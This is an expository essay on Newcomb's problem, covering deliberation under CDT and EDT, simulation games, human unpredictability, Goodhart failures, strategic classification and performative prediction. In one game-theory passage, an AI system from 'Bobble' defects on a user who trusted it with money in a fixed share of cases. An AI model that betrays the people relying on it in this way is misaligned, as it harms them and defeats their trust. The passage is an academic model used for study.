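Suppose R is 0.8. EDT recommends taking one box and betting that the forecast was right, which is worth $85 on average. A follower of CDT who compares complete plans will reject this plan, because taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more whatever the forecast was. For the same reason, they will reject taking both boxes and betting "right" in favour of taking one and betting "wrong", so both remaining plans involve betting "wrong".

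If the agent is nearly sure it will take one box, the probability that the forecast was one-boxing is about 0.8. Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" is then worth about $135, compared with $75 for taking one box and betting "wrong", so the agent switches to taking both. Once it is nearly sure it will take both, the probability that the forecast was one-boxing falls to about 0.2. Taking both and betting "wrong" is then worth about $15, so the agent switches back to taking one.

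Neal imagines that the agent records its current choice by pressing a button, and that the choice becomes final at an unknown moment in the last ten minutes. An agent who reasons this way will keep pressing the button. Its final choice will be random for practical purposes, because the exact timing of each press might depend on whether the agent was thinking about dinner or fidgeting in an uncomfortable chair. Forbidding the agent to randomize here would in effect forbid this way of applying CDT.

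If the predictor cannot foresee the result of this switching, it cannot be as reliable as the problem assumes. The agent is indifferent between the two remaining plans only when it thinks the two forecasts are equally likely. But if each forecast has probability one half, and the choice is independent of the forecast, the forecast is right half the time, while the bets assume that R is above 0.75. Neal concludes that no ordinary method, such as category prediction, could make Newcomb insurance work. The predictor would need an extremely detailed simulation even to be right 80 percent of the time.

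His conclusion depends on how many agents compare complete plans. A more far-sighted follower of CDT realizes that, with R at 0.8, they will bet "right" once they have chosen, so they compare only the two plans that include this bet. If they start out thinking that the predictor probably forecast one-boxing, taking one box looks better, and leaning towards it makes them more confident that one-boxing was forecast. If they start out thinking that two-boxing was probably forecast, the same process leads them to take both boxes. Ahmed describes this reasoning, and Neal accepts that it appears stable but doubts that a first impression would survive much deliberation. If it did, a predictor could forecast these agents by finding out their first impressions.

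### Games in which one player can simulate the other

Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule and has no stake in the result. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which the predictor is a player with its own goals. This player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other player and learn exactly what that player will do, including the result of any randomizing. The other player cannot tell whether it has been simulated.

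In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage it. If she trusts the system and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses everything and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice couldn't simulate the system, Bobble would have it defect, so she would leave her money in the bank. Bobble therefore shares part of the system's code, which lets Alice simulate it at a cost of $7,000.

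This doesn't lead to complete trust, because if Bobble always cooperated, Alice would trust it blindly to save the $7,000 cost of simulating, and Bobble would then gain by defecting. In the equilibrium that helps both of them, Bobble defects 7 percent of the time, and Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. At that rate of defection, simulating saves Alice an average of $7,000 (7 percent of $100,000), which is exactly what it costs. If simulation cost only $1,000, Bobble would defect 1 percent of the time, but Alice would simulate just as often.

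Bobble gains by making itself more predictable, just as an agent gains by convincing Newcomb's predictor that it will take one box. The opposite is true in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in these games, the option to simulate never leaves the simulator worse off in equilibrium and never benefits the simulated player.

Being predictable can even hurt both players. In another of their examples, two people can start a business together, and one of them protects the profits with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess means jail, so the other partner doesn't try to guess, and both do well. If the other partner could easily simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money. The partner who sets the password would foresee this and refuse to start the business.

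These results assume that the simulator can foresee the outcome of the other player's random device. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so the simulator learns only the probabilities of the other player's actions. Against a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a simulator that foresees the outcome wins every round, but one that learns only the probabilities gains no advantage.

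It is also useless in a simple trust game. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, who sends a robot to act for him. If it cooperates, each of them gains $20,000, and if it defects, Bob takes all of Alice's money. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn how often the robot cooperates. Bob knows that she won't walk away over a 1 percent risk, so he lowers the rate from 100 to 99 percent, and then further. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot whose rate c satisfies

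c × $20,000 − (1 − c) × $100,000 ≥ 0,

which means a rate of at least 83.3 percent. But at this rate she gains almost nothing by trusting the robot, so she cannot recover the $2,000. She therefore doesn't simulate, and since Bob would exploit blind trust, she doesn't lend him the money either.

An agent in Newcomb's problem can have the same incentive to stay just above the predictor's cutoff. But the predictor loses nothing by filling the box for such an agent, while Alice has to cover her costs.

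Simulation helps again if Alice can also choose to trust Bob only partly, which lowers both the possible profit and the possible theft. Bob wants her full trust, but she would switch to partial trust if he cooperated less than about 88 percent of the time. He therefore has a reason to cooperate at about that rate, which leaves Alice with a real profit. If simulation takes few enough resources, both players gain. When one player needs privacy, learning only the probabilities of that player's actions can also be better for both than learning the exact action. For example, a partner who chooses a password at random can let the other see the method without revealing the password.

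*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers AI agents that can jointly simulate the situation they are in, including the simulations run inside it. Such games are equivalent to repeated games, in which players can have reasons to cooperate that are absent when they meet only once. Agents that agree to joint simulation would be choosing to be predictable. Joint simulation would probably require each player's consent, so according to the paper, players are likely to use it only when all of them expect to gain.

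### People who try to be unpredictable

A person without a coin or other random device has to randomize in their head, and people do this badly. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that played a guessing game against visitors and colleagues. In each round the player chose one of two options, and the machine won if it had guessed the choice. It based its guesses on patterns in how the player had responded to earlier wins and losses. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3 percent. That is only slightly better than chance, but luck is extremely unlikely to explain it over so many rounds.

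Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice in between. For each situation, it recorded whether the player had repeated or changed their choice the last two times it arose. If they had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it predicted at random. A player who knew this could win three rounds out of four by repeating their choice the first two times each situation arose, changing it the next two times, and so on. But it is hard to keep track of all eight situations in one's head.

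Aaronson's key-press program worked on the same principle and was right considerably more often. One reason is that people who try to press keys at random switch between them too often. The student who kept the program's accuracy at chance shows that some people can avoid such patterns, at least for a while.

These machines learned from a long record of one player's choices in the same game, which Newcomb's predictor doesn't have, and they had to predict only seconds ahead. The players also had no reason to prefer one option except to avoid being predicted, whereas Newcomb's agent stands to gain a million dollars from being forecast as a one-boxer. The results do suggest that a predictor may do better than chance against agents who say they will choose at random in their heads. Against a player who tossed a fair coin, however, each machine would have been right half the time on average.

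Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested people against a predictor that read their brain signals. An electrical signal called the readiness potential usually builds up over the motor areas of the brain before a voluntary movement. In the game, as *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes it, subjects waited about two seconds after a green light came on and could then press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light appeared.

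In the first phase, the red light came on at random times. The experimenters used recordings from this phase to train a computer to recognize each subject's readiness potential. In the second phase, the computer turned on the red light when it detected that a press was coming. In the third, the subjects knew the computer was trying to predict them and were asked to avoid being predicted.

Subjects could still cancel the movement if the red light appeared more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement was due to begin. If the light appeared later than that, they could not stop themselves from moving. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* adds that this point of no return probably varies from one attempt to the next, and that it may be impossible to tell on a single attempt whether a subject has passed it.

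The red light in effect showed subjects the forecast, so those who saw it in time could falsify it by not moving, whereas Newcomb's predictor keeps its forecast hidden. The computer also forecast whether and when a person would move, not which of two options they would choose after thinking about them. Its useful lead was a fraction of a second, which, as with Slezak's EEG predictor, leaves no time to deliberate in front of two boxes.

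A subject who could hide the signal would not need to cancel the movement. *Suppress Me if You Can* tested whether people can learn to hide it. After each voluntary movement, participants saw how large their readiness potential had been, and they tried to find a way of moving that kept it as small as possible. There was no evidence that they could. An agent may therefore be unable to control some of the signs a predictor relies on, even after learning what they are and practising with feedback.

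However, a signal that people cannot suppress may still be unreliable. Many studies align their brain recordings with the moment the subject pressed a button. *Predict or classify* points out that this leaves out every time the subject prepared to press it and then decided not to. Such a study can show that the signal usually comes before a press, but not how often it appears without one. It therefore cannot show how often a predictor would be wrong if it forecast a press whenever it saw the signal.

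## Whether a pattern survives the agent's knowing of it

A predictor that uses a questionnaire, a gene or a brain signal relies on a pattern in the choices of other people, who may not have known about the pattern or the predictor's accuracy. The agent in front of the boxes knows about both, and Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect the agent to behave differently.

### Announcing the accuracy

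Knowing the predictor's accuracy, R, can by itself change what people do. Someone who hears that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time has more reason to take one box than someone who hears 51 percent. One-boxing rates measured among people who believe R is 70 percent may not hold among people who believe it is 60 percent. The predictor needs a self-consistent accuracy, a value of R that it can still achieve after telling everyone that value.

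Neal describes how the search for an accuracy that remains correct once announced could fail. People who hear that the accuracy is 0.7 might behave in a way that limits the predictor to 0.65. If the predictor then announces 0.65 to new people, its accuracy might fall to 0.6, and so on down to 0.5, which it can always achieve by tossing a coin. Category prediction could then never produce a Newcomb problem, because EDT and CDT conflict only when the accuracy is above 0.5005.

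He doubts that this would happen. A lower announced accuracy probably makes people more likely to take both boxes, but he sees little or no reason for it to make them less predictable. His example with two groups supports him. Suppose a lower announcement halves the one-boxing rate in each group, from 55 to 27.5 percent in the small one and from 5 to 2.5 percent in the large one. The best accuracy falls only from 77.0 to 76.0 percent, because most of the remaining one-boxers belong to the small group. It would fall much further if the announcement mainly reduced one-boxing in the small group, since the two groups would then behave more alike.

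The predictor also doesn't have to announce the best accuracy it can achieve. If it could reach 0.72 with people who have been told its accuracy is 0.7, it can make the announcement true by tossing a coin for one forecast in eleven. Accuracy therefore slides to 0.5 only if every announcement above 0.5005 makes people too unpredictable for that announcement to be true. Neal regards this as an empirical question, and says his argument needs only a self-consistent R that is easy to imagine.

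In Neal's simpler version, the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. The agents are told that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which. This announcement is true if the larger group, one-boxers or two-boxers, makes up exactly a share R of the population. Neal claims that such an R above 0.5 exists if two conditions hold. The share of one-boxers must change continuously with the announced R, and it must not be exactly one half when the announced R is 0.5. The second condition is easy to accept, because hardly anyone would leave $1,000 behind if the forecast were no better than chance.

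The proof resembles the one for public forecasts of traffic. The larger camp's share exceeds the announced R when R is 0.5, but can't exceed it when R is 1. If the share varies continuously with the announced R, the two must be equal somewhere in between. Neal adds that there may be several such values, that the value could conceivably lie below 0.5005, and that people might react differently to round numbers, which would break the continuity.

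A self-consistent value can exist and still be hard to find. Suppose that nobody takes one box when the announced R is 0.5, and that the share of one-boxers rises steadily to 80 percent at an announced R of 1. The self-consistent value is about 0.692, because 69.2 percent then take both boxes. If the predictor starts by announcing 0.70 and then announces each majority it observes, it observes 68, 71, 66 and 74 percent, moving further from the self-consistent value each time. If it instead announces the midpoint between its last announcement and the last observation, it announces 0.70, 0.69 and 0.693, and soon settles.

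Shafir and Tversky's experiment shows how far an announcement can be from the truth. They told participants that 92 percent of those who had taken one box had found the larger prize, compared with 17 percent of those who had taken both. They had invented both the figures and the program, and even the rule they found afterwards was much less accurate than the figures implied. Neal thinks they might have found a self-consistent accuracy well above 0.5 by repeating the experiment with lower figures. But they tried only one announcement, so we can't tell how much it influenced the participants' choices. The participants also had little reason to question it, since the stakes were small and they answered dozens of questions in about 40 minutes.

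### An inclination the agent can notice

Ahmed suggested that these participants thought the program detected whatever caused their first inclinations. If so, he argued, they didn't face Newcomb's problem, because they could feel those inclinations. Neal accepts the inference but sees little reason to think the participants believed this about the program.

Ahmed was relying on the tickle defence, which philosophers developed for a medical problem. Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a lesion tends to cause both. She would enjoy smoking, and it cannot give her the lesion. Neal knows of nobody who denies that she should smoke. Under EDT, it seems she should not, because deciding to smoke would be evidence that she has the lesion. Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving. Once Susan notices the craving, she already has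 the evidence that deciding to smoke would have given her. Among people with the same craving, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than non-smokers, so under EDT she may smoke.

Huttegger gives a version for the boxes. Suppose that the agent feels a tickle in its left little finger if the million is in the box, and feels nothing otherwise. If M means that the million is there, T is what the agent feels and A is its choice, then

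Pr(M | T and A) = Pr(M | T).

The tickle screens off the choice from the forecast, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Eells held that a rational agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires always screens off the choice in this way. Richard Jeffrey, who founded EDT, placed the tickle later. He held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, so those screen off the choice. Huttegger complains that both treated deliberation too casually, since they didn't explain how the agent gets from its initial beliefs and desires to its final ones.

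Neal finds the defence perhaps too clever. He suspects that people think Susan should smoke because they reason causally, and that they bring up cravings only afterwards. But whichever decision theory is correct, the defence also implies that agents who notice a sign the predictor relies on may stop behaving as it predicts.

Take again the predictor that measures first inclinations, on which nine out of ten agents act. Now suppose that half of the agents with each inclination find out how the predictor works, notice their own inclination and take both boxes. For 1,000 agents:

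| First inclination | Knows the method? | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | No | 225 | 25 |
| One box | Yes | 0 | 250 |
| Both boxes | No | 25 | 225 |
| Both boxes | Yes | 0 | 250 |

The predictor is still right about 90 percent of the one-boxers (225 of 250), but its accuracy about two-boxers has dropped from 90 percent to 63 percent (475 of 750). Of the 500 agents inclined to take one box, only 225 now do so. A predictor that updates its rates and follows the majority would forecast two-boxing for this group too and leave the opaque box empty for everyone. Neal similarly argues that only a rare participant in Pollock's story can have the chance to take the genetic test, because if many did, their choices would spoil the predictor's data.

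Ahmed replies to the tickle defence in the case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the two players share "a chancy mechanism of deliberation". Even if a player knew everything about her initial beliefs and desires, and which way she was leaning at every stage, her choice would still be evidence about what the other player does. To remove this evidence, she would have to know what choice her reasoning will lead to, and she can find that out only by deciding.

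This seems right, and it also applies to a predictor that follows the agent's deliberation to its end. The sign that predictor relies on is the agent's conclusion, so the agent cannot notice it early and then depart from it. However, an agent may know beforehand how its reasoning will end. For example, someone who has spent years defending CDT in print can foresee that they will take both boxes, and that any competent predictor has foreseen it too.

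Oddly, as Neal points out, Ahmed rejects the same idea in Susan's case. Ahmed thinks it absurd that the lesion could work by changing which decision theory people follow, because it must make people smoke whether or not they have heard of the correlation, and EDT and CDT give the same advice to those who haven't. Neal answers with a story in which everyone has heard of the correlation and wants to smoke, and interviews find no difference between smokers' and non-smokers' beliefs and desires. The only explanation left is that the lesion makes people reason as CDT recommends, without producing a craving from which they could tell they have it.

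Eells objected instead that a common cause cannot influence which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this would be true only if everyone had already found the correct theory. The long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many careful people have not, whichever side is right.

Neal has the stronger argument in this exchange. Participants in Newcomb's problem all want money and hold the same beliefs about the boxes, so if they choose differently, they must be using different decision rules or applying the same rule with different skill. The predictor therefore has to look for signs of how people reason. An agent is less likely to feel these signs than to feel a craving, though it may know about them from its own past arguments.

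### Looking like a one-boxer

Agents who know the sign can also show it on purpose. An agent who looks like a one-boxer during the examination and then takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, the best outcome in the problem. A full box is worth $1,000,000 to that agent, as it is to an honest one-boxer. If a sign raises the probability of a one-boxing forecast by 50 percentage points, a determined, risk-neutral two-boxer should be willing to spend up to $500,000 to display it.

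Many signs take far less than that to fake. The agent can give a false answer to a questionnaire, or buy the books that one-boxers tend to own. People do such things for much smaller rewards. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of what happened after a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16 percent to seem less wealthy.

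David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the failures under Goodhart's law into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. In each type, someone uses a proxy in place of what they care about. Here the predictor uses the sign as a proxy for the choice.

A regressional failure comes from the gap between a measure and what it is meant to track. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Likewise, a predictor that tries many rules on 40 people and keeps the one with the best score should expect that rule to do worse on the next 40. An extremal failure comes from applying a pattern outside the range in which it was found. For example, a pattern found in people who think for a few minutes about a dollar may not hold for someone who thinks for a week about a million dollars.

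A causal failure occurs when changing the proxy doesn't change what it stood for. If one-boxers tend to have read a certain novel, handing out copies will not turn two-boxers into one-boxers. In an adversarial failure, somebody deliberately manipulates the proxy. Disguise is adversarial, and it works only because the proxy doesn't cause the choice. A two-boxer can read the novel and still take both boxes. Regressional and extremal failures don't require deliberate manipulation, so they can ruin a forecast even about someone who has never heard of the predictor.

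Some signs resist disguise better than others:

| What the predictor examines | Can a two-boxer fake it? |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions, books owned, opinions expressed | Yes, often cheaply |
| Place of birth, brain volume, gene variants | Hardly, though an agent who knows its own category may be able to infer the forecast |
| How the agent will reason in front of the boxes | Only by becoming someone who takes one box |

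Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, helps explain the last row. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable machine will read your intention at midnight. If you have the intention, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, and you can keep it even if you don't drink the toxin.

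You know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have either received the million or missed it, and will have no reason to make yourself ill. If you expect to act on your reasons, you can't expect to drink, and it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do something you are sure you won't do. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them. They need reasons to do the thing itself. He excluded tricks such as hypnosis, or hiring someone to punish you if you don't drink.

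A follower of CDT who is about to meet the predictor is in a similar position. Before the examination, its state of mind can still influence the forecast, so CDT gives it reason to become someone who will take one box. But the agent knows that once the boxes are in front of it, following CDT will mean taking both. It can't form the intention to take one box while it expects to go on reasoning this way. If it manages to change how it reasons, and the change lasts, it will take one box and get the million without having fooled the predictor.

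The billionaire pays for an intention held at midnight, whatever the person does later, while Newcomb's predictor has to forecast an act. Someone who sincerely forms the required intention and later changes their mind would collect the billionaire's money, and would also fool a predictor that measured only intentions.

Spohn denied in 2011 that this is a real difficulty. He thinks the agent has in effect decided before the forecast, even if it has never considered the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view the agent already held. Neal objects that this contradicts common sense, since people can reconsider a view and reach a different one. His objection is fair for people in general, but Spohn's description fits some people, and these are the people a predictor will get right if it examines only their present attitudes.

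An agent could also bind itself before the examination by signing a contract to pay a stranger $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Taking both would then leave it $1,000 worse off than taking one, so even CDT recommends taking one, and the predictor only has to read the contract. Kavka excluded this kind of arrangement, and it changes the payoffs, so the agent no longer faces Newcomb's problem. Signing is still a good sign that the agent will take one box, because the contract costs nothing to someone who would do so anyway.

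### Rules that allow for disguise

Computer scientists study this contest under the name of strategic classification. In the model that Björkegren and colleagues use, everyone has a natural level of some behaviour, x₀, and can raise it at a cost. A published rule pays each person b for every unit of the behaviour, x. If the cost of departing from the natural level is ½c(x − x₀)², the person does best by choosing

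x = x₀ + b/c.

A larger reward b leads to more faking, and a higher cost c leads to less. If c is the same for everyone, faking doesn't make the rule less accurate, because everyone's x rises by the same amount and the rule can subtract it. But if c varies between people, two people with different natural levels can end up with the same x, and the rule can't distinguish them. Suppose that b is 2. Someone with a natural level of 5 and a cost of 0.5 raises their behaviour by 4, to 9. Someone with a natural level of 8 and a cost of 2 raises theirs by 1, also to 9.

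Faking can even help if it is easiest for the people the rule is meant to pick out. The contract in the last example works this way, since it is expensive only for someone who intends to take both boxes.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight designed a method that anticipates faking. It estimates how costly each behaviour is to change, and then chooses the rule that will be most accurate once people have adjusted to it. A behaviour that predicts well in old data gets little weight if people can easily change it. They compared this method with ordinary ones in a simulation with three behaviours, which they chose to show how badly ordinary methods can fail. The most predictive behaviour was also the easiest to fake. The ordinary rule was refitted using the data from all earlier rounds:

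| Rule | Average squared error if nobody adjusts | Average squared error once people adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, fitted to old data | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| After one refit | 3.3 | 626 |
| After two refits | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| After 1,000 refits | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Rule that anticipates faking | 9.2 | 1.94 |

The rule that anticipates faking is much less accurate than the ordinary one for people who don't know about the rule, but it does well with people who respond to it. It needs good, but not perfect, estimates of how hard each behaviour is to fake. When Björkegren and colleagues gave it estimates that were twice too high and ignored how the behaviours interact, its error was 10.8, still far below 3,961.

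Refitting did almost as well only after the designers had announced about a thousand rules and watched people respond to each. When they refitted the rule using only the latest round, its weight on the easily faked behaviour alternated between high and low without settling.

### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (2020) examines when repeated refitting settles if forecasts are performative, meaning that they influence what they forecast. Refitting here means fitting a rule to data, using it, collecting the data that people produce in response, and fitting the rule again. A rule is stable if refitting gives the same rule back. A stable rule is the counterpart of a single self-consistent forecast.

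The main theorem gives a condition that involves three numbers:

- ε measures how sensitive people are. It limits how much the data can change when the rule changes a little.
- γ measures how sharply the error grows as the rule moves away from the best one for the current data. If γ is large, the best rule is well defined.
- β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change when the data or the rule changes.

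If ε is less than γ/β, refitting converges to a single stable rule from any starting rule, and each refit changes the rule less than the one before.

When the rule is a single number and the predictor minimizes squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε only has to be below 1. The drivers on the coast road meet this condition, because raising the forecast by 10 percentage points lowers the traffic by 5, which makes ε 0.5. A forecaster who always repeats the last observed share would announce 80, 40, 60, 50 and 55 percent, approaching the correct forecast of 53.3. In the example of announced accuracy, the majority changes by 16 percentage points for every 10 in the announcement, so ε is 1.6. Successive announcements therefore get farther apart, although a self-consistent value exists.

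*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. For some responses, there is no stable number to converge to. In one example from the original paper, the rule alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The rule also alternates for the contrary agent whose choice jumps at an announced probability of one half. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a problem in which the best number to announce is one half, although no stable number exists. The same is true of the contrary agent. Announcing one half gives a squared error of 0.25, and announcing any other number gives a larger error.

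An overview of the field, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes the theorem as an algorithmic counterpart of the 1954 result on public forecasts. The theorem shows how a forecaster can reach the stable rule, and it doesn't require that perfect private prediction be possible. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) extends the theorem by proving that refitting can converge for somewhat more responsive populations if it also uses data from earlier rounds. This fits the examples in which averaging old and new observations helped.

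A stable rule can still be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable rule has the largest error of any available rule, and the difference can be arbitrarily large. In its example, this happens whenever ε is more than half of γ/β, and refitting reliably leads to this worst rule if ε is also less than γ/β. A predictor that refits until its rule stops changing therefore knows that the rule is consistent with people's responses, but still has to check its accuracy.

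Each agent chooses once, so these results can help Newcomb's predictor only across many agents. The predictor can refit its rule after each group of agents and use the new rule on the next. The rule can settle if the agents as a group respond smoothly, as a large crowd of contrary drivers does.

### A test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on 1,557 smartphone owners in and around Nairobi. They built an app that imitated a common kind of lender in Kenya, which chooses borrowers based on how applicants use their phones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number and length of calls, and paid participants every week through a mobile money service.

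In some weeks participants got no reward for changing anything, so the app recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks it offered randomly chosen participants money for one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text message, up to 250 shillings. These offers showed how easily people could change each behaviour. For every US cent offered per text, participants sent about 24 more texts. For every cent offered per person called during working hours, they called only about 0.5 more people. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple features such as the average length of calls were easier to change than complicated features such as how much the length varied. People at the 90th percentile found faking 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th.

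In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. Some of them could see the rule it used and others could not. Showing people the rule reduced the accuracy of the ordinary methods by 23 percent on average, but that of the method that anticipates faking by only about 8 percent. These figures come from the 2020 version of the study. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) were still revising it in August 2026, the date on an appendix that uses the new title *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

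So a pattern can largely hold after people learn of it if the rule allows for their response. But these patterns were weak to begin with: twelve features of phone use together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in monthly income. The rewards were also small, and people would fake much more carefully for a million dollars than for $10.

The app was also meant to detect facts that participants could not change within the week. A poor participant who texted like a rich one was still poor, so the app was wrong whenever the imitation worked. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that passes itself off as a one-boxer can become one by taking one box. Whether it does so depends on what it thinks when the boxes are in front of it, and a method that estimates only how hard each sign is to fake cannot predict that.
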